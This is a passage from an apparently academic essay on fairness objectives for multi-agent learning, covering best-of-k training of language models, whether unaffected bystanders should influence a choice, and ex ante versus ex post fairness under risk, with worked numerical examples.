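Researchers have also applied this idea to language models. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem many times and keep any answer that passes the tests. The attempts then resemble a search team, because one success is enough. Ordinary training maximises the average reward of an attempt. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the expected value of the best of k attempts:

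E[max(r₁, …, rₖ)]

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. If answers are simply right or wrong and each attempt succeeds with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a quantity known as pass@k. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

In best-of-k training, all k attempts come from one model and usually can't see each other, so they differ only by chance. Suppose two robots in that position are searching for a hiker lost in one of two valleys, with a 60% chance of being in the first. If both always search the first valley, they rescue the hiker 60% of the time. If each tosses a coin to choose a valley, each finds the hiker only half the time, but at least one succeeds 75% of the time. Training on the average result therefore favours always searching the first valley, while training on the better of the two results favours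 the coin toss. This is why best-of-k training can preserve diversity.

Robots that coordinated would always succeed, and language models can gain from coordination too. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that letting each attempt depend on the results so far can raise the expected best score by about 24% in some problems when there are many attempts. For example, a model can secure a safe partial score first and then take a risk to try for a full one.

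Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that for any single problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 8, this weight is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 for one it solves half the time, and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. Taking the maximum over attempts therefore gives priority to the problems the model does worst on, much as alpha-fairness gives priority to the agents with the lowest returns.

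Ordinary training keeps updating the model on problems it has nearly mastered, which can narrow the range of answers it gives. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that 15 further passes through the training data raised the success rate of a single attempt from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Ordinary training doesn't always have this effect, however. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that it raised a small model's chance of success in 32 attempts from 62.7% to 69.4%.

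Best-of-k training doesn't reward a model for finding several different right answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k depends only on p, the chance that a single attempt is right, so a model that always repeats one correct answer gets a perfect score. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, consider an engineer who needs to know every minimal set of faults that can bring down a server. A power failure alone might be enough, or the failure of both disks. A model could always be right by answering that everything had failed, but that wouldn't help the engineer diagnose the problem. Their objective scores a whole group of answers by how many combinations of faults it accounts for, and credits each answer with what the group would lose without it, so a duplicate gets no credit. On logic problems with known solutions, their method found most of the minimal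 sets, while methods that judged each answer separately found at most a quarter. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "set reinforcement learning" for objectives like this one, which score a set of attempts and can't be reduced to scores for single attempts.

### Gains and losses

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) compared ordinary training with best-of-8 training on programming problems and on the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Tang and colleagues made the same comparison on competitive programming with a larger model.

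| Test | Training objective | Success in one attempt | Success in many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Walder and Karkhanis) | Average | 37.7% | 61.0% (16 attempts) |
| | Best of 8 | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| Competitive programming (Tang and colleagues) | Average | 26.2% | 39.8% (100 attempts) |
| | Best of 8 | 20.6% | 51.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (Walder and Karkhanis) | Average | 2.0% | 8.2% (16 attempts) |
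| | Best of 8 | 26.7% | 44.5% |

On both programming tests, best-of-8 training did much better over many attempts and somewhat worse on a single one. Barakat and colleagues found that it can make a model worse at single attempts than it was before training. Over five runs on mathematics problems, success in eight attempts rose by 1.65 percentage points, while success in one attempt fell by 2.40. They attribute the drop to the model using the same parameters for every problem. An update that helps with a hard problem can hurt results on easier ones, and best-of-k training gives those easier problems almost no weight.

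On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, best-of-8 training improved single attempts as well. Ordinary training had stalled, probably because the model rarely tried anything that worked. On mathematics problems, Walder and Karkhanis avoided the loss by training on the best of eight attempts for the first 1,500 steps and on the average after that. The model did better over several attempts without losing accuracy on a single attempt.

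The maximum is the right objective only if something can pick out the best attempt, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. If users see a single unchecked answer, the average better describes what they get. Tang and colleagues also trained models on whether the majority answer was right, for cases where the model makes several attempts and submits the most common answer.

### Inequality and missing signals

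The maximum violates the transfer principle, since it rises when return moves from a worse-off agent to the best-off one. This is harmless when the returns are scores for drafts of a computer program, because nobody loses anything when a draft is bad. It would matter if the returns were people's earnings or the quality of service that users received. An objective fitted to the task measures how much the team achieves, so a designer who cares how returns are distributed among agents must address that separately.

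The maximum also gives little guidance to agents that don't change the result. In the method of Tang and colleagues, an attempt's credit is the best reward in the group minus the best reward without that attempt. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the others get 0. Raising the third score from 0.3 to 0.7 would not change any of these credits. With right-or-wrong rewards, an attempt gets credit only if it is the sole success in its group. A group of eight has exactly one success 38% of the time if the model solves the problem in one attempt out of ten, but only 3% of the time if it succeeds in half its attempts and 7% if it succeeds in one out of a hundred.

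The minimum has a similar weakness. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes rewards that a model earns only if its answer passes every check. An answer that passes nine of ten checks scores the same as one that passes none, and if no answer passes all ten, training gets no signal from the reward. These checks all apply to a single answer, but the same would be true of a chain of agents in which every agent must succeed.

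Researchers spread credit across attempts in several ways. Walder and Karkhanis generate 16 attempts and average over all possible groups of eight, so an attempt that isn't the best of the 16 can still earn credit as the best of many smaller groups. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, this method scored 26.7% in single attempts, compared with 6.0% for the method of Tang and colleagues. *SPIRAL* (2026) credits each attempt with the average score of the sets that include it. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every member of a set the same credit. This guarantees a signal for all of them but also rewards attempts that contributed nothing, which is the usual free-rider problem of team rewards. Even with better credit, Poiani and colleagues prove that learning to maximise the best of k attempts can require about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning.

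## Should agents whom a choice does not affect influence it?

Alpha-fairness and generalized Gini objectives both favour worse-off agents, and they often agree on the best policy. But they differ in how they treat bystanders, the agents that get the same return whichever option the designer picks. A bystander's return can reverse the choice under a Gini objective but makes no difference under alpha-fairness.

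### A bystander that changes the answer

Suppose policy D gives agent 1 a return of 16 and agent 2 a return of 40, while policy E gives them 20 and 33. Agent 3 gets the same return under both policies. The designer weights the lowest of the three returns by 1/2, the middle one by 1/3 and the highest by 1/6.

If agent 3 has 0, it gets the largest weight, and agents 1 and 2 get 1/3 and 1/6. Policy D then scores 16/3 + 40/6 = 12 and policy E scores 20/3 + 33/6 = 12.17, so E scores higher. If agent 3 has 80, it gets the smallest weight, and agents 1 and 2 get 1/2 and 1/3. D then scores higher, with 34.67 to E's 34.33.

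If E is chosen, agent 2 loses 1.75 units for every unit that agent 1 gains. That is worthwhile if agent 1's weight is twice agent 2's, but not if it is only one and a half times as large. Whether E is worthwhile changes when agent 3's return passes 38.

Other objectives treat the same choice as follows:

| Group objective | Agent 3 has 0 | Agent 3 has 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | D (56 to 53) | D (136 to 133) |
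| Nash welfare | E (660 to 640, if agent 3 has 1 instead of 0) | E (52,800 to 51,200) |
| Rank weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | E (12.17 to 12) | D (34.67 to 34.33) |
| Sum of the products of each pair of returns | E (660 to 640) | D (5,120 to 4,900) |
| Maximin | Tie (0 to 0) | E (20 to 16) |
| Leximin | E | E |

The sum, Nash welfare, leximin and alpha-fairness at any curvature are separable, so agent 3's return doesn't affect how they rank the two policies. For example, alpha-fairness with c = 0.5 ranks D higher whatever agent 3 receives. Maximin isn't separable, because when agent 3 receives nothing, its return is the minimum under both policies and maximin ranks them equally.

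In *Lessons from economics*, Broome uses the sum of pairwise products to show that a non-separable objective needn't be defined in terms of rank or inequality. When all returns are positive, the sum rises if any agent's return rises, or if a transfer between two agents narrows the gap between their returns.

Leximin ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6), but it ranks (5.001, 6) above (5, 100), so a tiny gain for the worst-off agent can outweigh any loss to the other. For this reason, no numerical score can reproduce its ranking. Training maximizes a number, so a designer who likes leximin has to approximate it. Alpha-fairness with a very large c and steeply falling rank weights both do this, but only the rank weights let unaffected agents influence the choice.

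### Why ignoring bystanders leads to a sum

The theorem that separable objectives are sums of transformed returns goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu, who proved it in 1960 for groups of at least three agents. If the ranking is continuous, rises with each agent's return and ignores bystanders, then some function of the form

W = v₁(R₁) + … + vₙ(Rₙ)

represents it. If the ranking also treats agents alike, all the v's are the same function. Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that a designer needn't check every possible group of bystanders, because if the ranking is separable for two overlapping groups, it is also separable for their overlap and for the two groups combined.

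The proof builds a scale for each agent's returns by comparing them with a fixed change in another agent's return. Under Nash welfare, for example, raising agent 1's return from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 8 counts exactly as much as raising agent 2's from 5 to 10. Numbering agent 1's returns of 1, 2, 4 and 8 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives its transformed return, which in this case is a logarithm.

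We need agent 3 to show that agent 1's steps are equal whatever we measure them against. Suppose some rise for agent 3 matches agent 1's step from 1 to 2. It then also matches agent 2's rise from 5 to 10. By separability, these two rises still match when agent 1 has a different return, so agent 3's rise must also match agent 1's step from 2 to 4. We therefore get the same ruler whether we build it with agent 2 or agent 3. By continuity, we can make the steps as small as we like.

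With only two agents, the condition rules out almost nothing. If a choice doesn't affect one agent, only the other's return can change, and any increasing objective favours the option that gives that other agent more. A Gini objective for two agents therefore satisfies the condition, although it isn't a sum of this kind.

Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978) adds the condition that the ranking must stay the same when we multiply every return by the same positive number or add the same constant to all of them. With this condition, an objective that treats agents alike has to be the plain sum. Gini objectives meet Maskin's condition but let unaffected agents influence the ranking. Alpha-fairness ignores unaffected agents, but its ranking can change when we add a constant. Leximin ignores unaffected agents and meets Maskin's condition, failing only continuity.

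So a designer who wants a continuous objective that favours worse-off agents must let either unaffected agents or the scale on which returns are measured influence the choice. Dependence on the scale may be easier to accept when the scale has a natural zero. Maskin mentions Amartya Sen's suggestion that there might be a level of utility below which misery dominates. In that case, adding a constant to utilities would matter because it could move agents across that level.

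### Reasons to ignore bystanders

Parfit called the separable position the priority view. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. Broome defines the view as separability plus the transfer principle, and notes that economists already treated it as their standard account of the value of equality.

Parfit's main argument for the priority view was the levelling-down objection, which Broome rejects. Any score, including the separable sum of square roots, can be written as the total minus an amount for the badness of inequality. Changing returns of (9, 1) to (1, 1) lowers the total from 10 to 2 and the sum of square roots from 4 to 2. The difference, which we could call the badness of inequality, falls from 6 to 0. If that makes levelling down "better in one respect", it does so under the priority view too. Broome thinks Harsanyi's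 theorem is a far stronger argument, because its assumptions about risk imply separability.

A separable rule also has a practical advantage. It needs less information, as Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) point out in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*. A government can plan for future risks without first estimating how well people lived in the distant past. Similarly, engineers would not need the returns of robots they retired last year. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber also mention a democratic argument, that only the people a decision affects should have a say in it.

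Engineers could keep a non-separable objective and leave the retired robots out, but this can cause conflicts over time. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) gives an example with two decision-makers who each want the highest average welfare among everyone who exists from their own decision onwards. (The average isn't separable when the number of people can vary, because whether an extra person raises it depends on how well off the others are.) The first can create either a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second decides, or a person with welfare −1, who will still be there. The second can then create either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6.

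If the person with 0 no longer exists when the second decision-maker chooses, the second prefers one person with 6 to three with 5. If the person with −1 still exists, the second prefers three people with 5, because they give an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. The first decision-maker foresees that creating the person with 0 will lead to an average of 3 and creating the person with −1 will lead to 3.5, and so creates the person with −1. Although the two decision-makers share a goal and know all the facts, both end up with lower averages than if a person with 0 had been followed by three people with 5, which would have given the first an average of 3.75 and the second an average of 5.

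Agents can also have a reason to interfere with a bystander whose welfare influences the choice. In the choice between D and E, agent 2 does better under D, which the rank weights favour only if agent 3 has more than 38. Agent 2 therefore gains from raising agent 3 above 38, and agent 1 gains from preventing this. A separable objective gives neither agent this reason to interfere. Tarsney and Thomas describe a case in which the inhabitants of one galaxy create vast numbers of creatures with welfare near zero, just to change what average-maximisers in another galaxy will choose. They don't consider this a weighty objection, since people can exploit almost any decision-maker in some way.

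### Reasons to compare agents

People who care about equality can reply that the return of the bystander, agent 3, affects how much the move from D to E reduces inequality. The rank weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 amount to taking the total, subtracting a quarter of the gaps between all pairs of agents, and dividing by three. The move always lowers the total by 3. If agent 3 has 0, it also reduces the gaps by 14, worth 3.5. If agent 3 has 80, the gaps shrink by only 8, worth 2, because agent 2 falls further behind agent 3. Inequality is a relation between agents, so we can't measure how a choice affects it by looking only at the agents whose returns change.

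The philosopher Larry Temkin defends equality on similar grounds. He thinks inequality matters because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and we can't tell whether someone has this complaint without knowing how others fare.

Anyone who compares agents must decide which to include. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, imagines a world divided into two halves that don't know about each other. Either one half has a well-being of 100 and the other 200, or everyone has 140. If the first state is worse because of its inequality, then inequality must be bad even when it has no effect on people's relations with each other. This also seems to imply that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. Parfit thinks that people who object only to inequality within a community are probably concerned about injustice there,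 not about inequality as such.

A separable objective can also favour 140 for everyone over a world where half the people have 100 and half have 200, without comparing the two halves. Under alpha-fairness with c = 2, the split world is as good as one where everyone has 133. Nash welfare narrowly favours the split, which it scores as equal to 141 for everyone. The preference for 140 is therefore weak evidence that we need to compare people.

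The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object to the priority view for a different reason. They argue that weighing one person's possible gain against someone else's loss raises a question of fairness that doesn't arise when the possible loss falls on the same person. An objective that applies one fixed curve to each person's welfare treats both cases the same way. Broome replies that intuitions about examples aren't enough, because Harsanyi's assumptions are also plausible, and objects that Otsuka and Voorhoeve never say which assumption they would give up. Fleurbaey and colleagues do find that when outcomes depend on chance, relaxing separability makes it easier to favour those who end up worst off.

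The case for comparing AI agents' returns seems strongest when the returns represent how well users of the same service fare, since those users could reasonably ask why others get more. The case is much weaker for robots in separate warehouses. A designer could compare returns within each group of agents and then add the groups' scores.

### Bystanders in large groups

In a large enough group, a single bystander has almost no influence. Suppose weights fall in equal steps from 1.5 for the worst-off agent to 0.5 for the best-off. With three agents, a bystander that overtakes agents 1 and 2 raises each of their weights by 0.5. With 1,001 agents, it raises each by only 0.001.

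Tarsney and Thomas prove that if the bystanders are numerous and the distribution of their welfare is fixed, many non-additive objectives make the same choices as a sum of transformed returns. For the weights just described, each affected agent contributes approximately

u(R) = R − ½ × (the average distance between R and the bystanders' returns).

This works because an affected agent's rank then depends almost entirely on the bystanders and hardly at all on how the other affected agents do. We can therefore calculate each affected agent's contribution separately and add them up.

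As a group, the bystanders still determine which transformation applies. If they all have 25, policy D contributes 11.5 + 32.5 = 44 and policy E contributes 17.5 + 29 = 46.5, so E wins. If they all have 0, or all have 80, D wins. In these last two cases, agents 1 and 2 are on the same side of the bystanders and have almost equal weights, so the policy with the higher total wins.

The result also depends on how a designer extends rank weights to larger groups:

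| Weights from worst to best | What the objective approaches as bystanders are added |
|---|---|
| Equal steps from 1.5 to 0.5, whatever the size of the group | A sum of transformed returns |
| 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on, levelling off at 1 | The plain sum |
| Each weight half the one before | Leximin |

In the middle row, agents ranked above a thousand bystanders all have weights very close to 1. An agent keeps substantial priority only if it is worse off than nearly everyone else. A designer who tested these weights on a team of three and then used them for a swarm could lose most of the protection for worse-off agents without noticing.

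Halving weights err in the opposite direction. Tarsney and Thomas consider a choice between giving two people 99 each and giving one 98 and the other 1,000, when all the bystanders have 100. Halving weights favour (98, 1,000) when there are no bystanders, but ten bystanders are enough to make them favour (99, 99), so that one person loses 901 units for the other to gain 1. In the ten-agent game of Zimmer and colleagues, such weights made a gain to the worst-off agent count 512 times as much as an equal gain to the best-off.

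Tarsney and Thomas consider the populations of whole worlds, and estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They leave open how many bystanders their result requires in general, since the number depends on the objective and the choice. Most experiments with learning agents use between two and ten agents, which is too few to rely on the result, so designers of small teams have to decide whether bystanders should count.

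In a large swarm, the question matters less for local decisions, such as which of two robots gets a charging point. A coordinator could publish the current distribution of returns, and each robot could use it to calculate its own weight without tracking every other robot. The coordinator would have to update the distribution as returns changed. But if all the robots share one neural network, a training update can change every robot's behaviour at once, so there may be no unaffected robots, however large the swarm is.

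## Is fairness judged before or after chance?

Most of the returns compared so far were certain, but learning agents' returns usually depend on chance. With a plain or weighted sum, the designer gets the same result by averaging over chance before or after combining the returns. Under other objectives, the order can change which policy is best.

An ex ante objective combines the agents' expected returns. An ex post objective combines the agents' returns within each possible outcome, then averages the results across outcomes. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe this as a choice between "the equality of prospects" and "the prospects for equality". They add that the Latin terms can mislead, because a designer applies either method before the outcome is known.

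### One prize and a coin

Peter Diamond gave the best-known case in 1967, as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Two agents want an indivisible prize. The designer can always give it to agent 1 or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it, and most people think the coin is fairer. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares these options with a third lottery, in which the coin decides whether both agents get a payoff of 1 or both get 0.

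| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected total | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin picks the winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sum scores all three lotteries equally. Ex ante maximin ranks the coin above favouring agent 1 but equal to the shared fate, even though the coin always leaves one agent with nothing while the other has the prize. Ex post maximin ranks the shared fate highest but scores the coin no better than favouring agent 1. Fleurbaey's intuition is that each lottery in the table is better than the one above it, and neither kind of maximin gives that order.

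Averaging the last two columns does give it, with scores of 0, 1/4 and 1/2. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed mixtures of this kind in 1997. Fleurbaey and colleagues object that such mixtures typically have the faults of both approaches, and each approach has a serious fault.

### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin has landed heads, so agent 1 should get the prize. If the designer now applies ex ante maximin to the remaining options, handing over the prize scores 0 and tossing again scores 1/2. The same reasoning will recommend a third toss after the second, and so on, so nobody will ever get the prize. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses this puzzle.

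People do change their minds in this way. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair before the draw, then switch once some of the uncertainty was resolved. For example, a lottery plan might give two households equal chances overall but give one of them all the blue tickets. After learning that the winning ticket is blue, most people would rather divide the blue tickets equally.

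Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed in 1992 that later decisions should depend on the past, so that a designer who has already tossed a coin has no reason to toss another. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the designer tosses again only when the first toss favours agent 1, agent 1 needs to win twice to get the prize. Judged from before the first toss, agent 1 then has a 1/4 chance and agent 2 has a 3/4 chance, whereas a single toss would have given them equal chances.

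Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three agents. The designer can give the prize to agent 1, or toss a coin between agents 2 and 3 at a small loss to the winner. The coin spreads the chances more evenly, but after the toss, the designer could avoid the loss by giving the prize to agent 1 instead. A designer who foresees this might decide that tossing is pointless. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a fair chance is itself a benefit, even to the agent who loses, and that ignoring the result would take this benefit away. Their reply works only if chances matter for their own sake, which defenders of ex post objectives deny.

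Remembering the toss doesn't remove another problem. Adler and Sanchirico compare a policy that gives two people 400 units of well-being each with one that gives 900 to one of them at random and nothing to the other. Divided by a hundred, and with a shared-luck policy added, the options are:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Separate luck | (9, 0) | (0, 9) |
| Shared luck | (9, 9) | (0, 0) |

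Ex ante maximin ranks separate luck above safety, by 4.5 to 4. But it also ranks a certain (4, 4) above a certain (9, 0) or (0, 9), so the designer picks a policy knowing that its result will be worse than safety's by the designer's own standard. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. Dominance is a much weaker requirement than expected utility, so it is harder to give up. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives the example of a climate change that will either help people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, the change is harmless by an ex ante objective, even though it is certain to cause great inequality.

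### Overruling everyone

Fleurbaey's defence of ex post objectives begins with Diamond's coin. Suppose a device selects the winner and shows the name on a label. If the label names agent 1, the situation is the same as giving agent 1 the prize, and if it names agent 2, an impartial designer should be just as satisfied. Covering the label changes nothing important. A coin about to be tossed is like the covered label, because the designer already knows that one agent will win and one will lose, but not which.

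Fleurbaey grants that tossing a coin is better if agent 1 would otherwise win through favouritism, for instance as the niece of the king's butler, but then the objection is to the favouritism. I find this convincing for interchangeable robots, but less so for users of a service, who may care about having had a chance.

Ex post objectives can overrule a preference that all the agents share. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post objective that favours equality must do so in some situations, and they accept this drawback. It seems acceptable with separate luck. Both agents expect 4.5, so both prefer the toss to a certain 4, but only because neither knows who will lose. Fleurbaey argues that respecting this agreement means respecting the agents' ignorance, since the loser would object if the result were known in advance.

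That defence doesn't cover shared luck, where the agents always end up equal. The sum of square roots (alpha-fairness with a curvature of 0.5, apart from a constant factor) is more cautious here than the agents want, as the sum of logarithms was in the earlier choice between a certain 6 and a coin toss. It scores the safe policy at 2 + 2 = 4 and shared luck at 3, the average of 6 and 0. Yet each agent expects 4.5 from the toss, compared with 4 from the safe policy, and there is no inequality to prevent.

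### Fleurbaey's repair

Fleurbaey solves this by converting each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent before averaging across the possible outcomes. The equivalent is the return that would be as good as the actual returns if every agent had it, like the equal returns matched to (7, 1) in the earlier comparison of curvatures. For the sum of square roots, the designer averages the agents' roots and squares the result. The outcome (9, 0) has an average root of 1.5, so its equivalent is 2.25.

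| Policy | Each agent's expected return | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared luck | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Separate luck | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 |

The new score matches the agents' preferences about shared luck and still penalises separate luck. It also ranks outcomes that involve no chance in the same order as before, because squaring the averages of square roots doesn't change which average is larger.

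Fleurbaey proves that any continuous ranking must take this form if it satisfies dominance, ranks a certain outcome above any other that gives every agent less, and follows the agents' shared preference about risk when they are equal in every possible outcome. The proof replaces each outcome with its equivalent, which dominance permits. All the agents then face the same lottery, so the group must rank lotteries as each agent does, by expected value.

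Maximin and the generalized Gini objective need no conversion if the rank weights add up to 1, because they already score an equal outcome at the return that everyone gets. Rank weights also have an advantage when chance doesn't change the order of the agents. Suppose a policy gives (9, 4) or (5, 0) with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain (6.9, 1.9). Both agents prefer the lottery, since they expect 7 and 2 from it. A Gini objective with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 also scores the lottery higher, by 3.67 to 3.57, while the square-root equivalent scores the certain option higher, by 4.01 to 3.75. Fleurbaey proves that, among continuous objectives that satisfy dominance and treat agents alike, only rank-weighted sums respect such preferences in general. If chance affects how much a team earns but not who is ahead, this is a good reason to prefer rank weights to alpha-fairness.

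The repair gives up separability, so the choice between two options for one agent can depend on the return of another agent whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose agent 1 can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2, which has an expected value of 2.2. Agent 2's return is the same either way. If agent 2 has 0, the gamble has the higher expected square-root equivalent, 0.55 to 0.50. If agent 2 has 2, the safe option scores higher, 2 to 1.93. The plain sum of square roots would ignore agent 2 in both cases, but it can reject a gamble that all the agents prefer when they win or lose together.

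Fleurbaey shows that no continuous objective with an aversion to inequality can fully escape this conflict while satisfying dominance. The following options illustrate why:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents play safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 gambles alone | (4.05, 2) | (0.05, 2) |
| Both share a gamble | (2.95, 2.95) | (0.95, 0.95) |

If only the affected agents' preferences count, gambling alone is better than playing safe, because agent 1 expects 2.05 and agent 2 is unaffected. Playing safe is better than the shared gamble, from which both agents expect 1.95, so gambling alone should also be better than the shared gamble. But the shared gamble has a higher square-root equivalent whichever way the coin lands (2.95 against 2.94 on heads, 0.95 against 0.67 on tails), so by dominance it is better than gambling alone. A weaker aversion to inequality produces the same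 contradiction with smaller changes to the numbers. Only a weighted sum avoids the contradiction, which gives Harsanyi's conclusion from weaker assumptions about unanimity and rationality.

Fleurbaey calls this "a quite serious challenge" to inequality aversion in general, but also argues that the unaffected agent's return can be relevant. If agent 2 has a return of 2, losing the gamble may make agent 1 the worst-off agent, while any gains would go to the better-off agent. Applied to generations, the same concern would discourage people from risking a life worse than their ancestors had, much as principles of sustainability do. Fleurbaey and colleagues later let the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. This allows for fair lotteries but does not resolve the main conflict.

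### Two criteria in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning face the same choice but use different terms for it. They call turning a list into one number "scalarising" it. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) means applying the objective to the expected returns, as ex ante objectives do. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) means applying it to each episode's returns and then averaging the results, as ex post objectives do.

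*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) gives an example in which the two criteria lead to different policies under Nash welfare. Its scores fit a choice among returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Under ESR, the best policy always chooses (4, 4), for a product of 16. Under SER, tossing a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is better. Each agent's expected return is then 5, for a product of 25, although the product in any one episode is 9.

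The criteria also require different kinds of policy. An SER policy may have to act at random, as with Diamond's coin. An ESR policy may have to remember what each agent has earned so far, and finding the best ESR policy for Nash welfare is computationally hard. Kim and colleagues combine the criteria by transforming each episode's returns, averaging the transformed returns over chance and then applying a second function to the averages. A designer could set each agent's attitude to risk with the transformation and the group's attitude to inequality with the second function. But if the second function favours equality between the averages, the objective can still violate dominance.

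Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, base the choice between SER and ESR on how often a policy will run. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so SER suits it. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the result of that treatment, so ESR is the better criterion.

A calculation supports this rule. If two agents toss a fair coin for one prize, each expects 0.5, but the poorer agent always ends up with 0. If they toss once for each of 100 prizes, each expects 50 and the poorer one gets about 46 on average, so the two criteria give nearly the same result. This reasoning holds only if the same agents stay in the group and later wins can make up for earlier losses. If the prizes were meals, an agent that lost ten tosses in a row would get little help from winning later.

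Mertens and colleagues also show that several timescales can matter in one problem. In their example, three workers share three tasks involving toxic substances. The most skilled worker receives a dose of about 17.5 from a day on the most toxic task, while the next most skilled receives 28. The penalty for a single day's exposure rises steeply around a dose of 25, so on any one day the most skilled worker should do that task. But 30 such days add up to 525, and the penalty for a month's exposure rises steeply around 400. Judging each day separately therefore gives one worker too much exposure over the month, while rotating the task exposes others to dangerous daily doses. Mertens and colleagues propose combining the penalties for different timescales in one objective.

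*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives a different reason for choosing SER, which is that maximising expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness". That is true in Diamond's sense, because expected maximin gives a coin toss the same score as always favouring agent 1. But SER gives the coin toss the same score as a shared fate, so it can't guarantee fair outcomes either.

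ESR is the stricter test for the paper's Gini objective. Because the objective is concave, the score of the average of two lists of returns is never lower than the average of their scores. A policy's SER score is therefore at least as high as its ESR score, and may be much higher. The rewards in the paper's method add up over an episode to the score of the realised returns, so when chance affects the returns, ordinary training on these rewards would raise ESR instead of the stated objective.

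Designers who choose SER must also decide which random events to average over before applying the objective. Xu and colleagues apply their alpha-fairness objective to each agent's expected return from a given starting state, then average over starting states. Suppose the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, and one agent gets 7 and the other 1, with equal odds of either getting the 7. If the starting state determines who gets the 7, the score is always log 7 + log 1 = 1.95. If a coin toss just after the start determines it, both agents expect 4 and the score is 2 log 4 = 2.77. The agents receive the same returns with the same probabilities in both cases, so a designer could raise the score just by moving the toss from before the episode to after its start.

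### When agents fail together

The order of averaging also affects how an objective treats failures that happen together. Suppose 100 agents each produce 1 if they work and 0 if they fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. There could always be exactly one failure, with the failing agent picked at random. The agents could fail independently. Or there could be a 1% chance that they all fail at once.

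| Score | Exactly one fails | Independent failures | All fail together or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Minimum of expected returns | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Expected square-root equivalent | 0.9801 | 0.9802 | 0.99 |
| Chance that at least one agent works | 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The expected sum is the same for one certain failure as for a 1% chance of total failure. Every other ex ante objective also gives equal values, because each agent's expected return is 0.99 in all three cases. An ex post sum of transformed returns doesn't separate the cases either, because it adds up a separate score for each agent. For example, the expected sum of square roots is 99 in every case. Expected maximin and the expected square-root equivalent do differ across the three cases, but they rank the common failure best, because it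 never leaves one agent worse off than another. Only the last row, which measures whether the group keeps functioning at all, ranks the common failure worst.

Ralph Keeney found a similar conflict in 1980, in work on risks to the public. *Equity and Public Risk* defines risk equity as a preference for spreading a given total of individual risks more evenly, and shows that it conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. Two people are enough to see why. Let u(f) be the value of an outcome in which f people die. Someone who cares about risk equity prefers two independent 50% risks of death to certain death for one person and safety for the other:

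¼ u(0) + ½ u(1) + ¼ u(2) > u(1)

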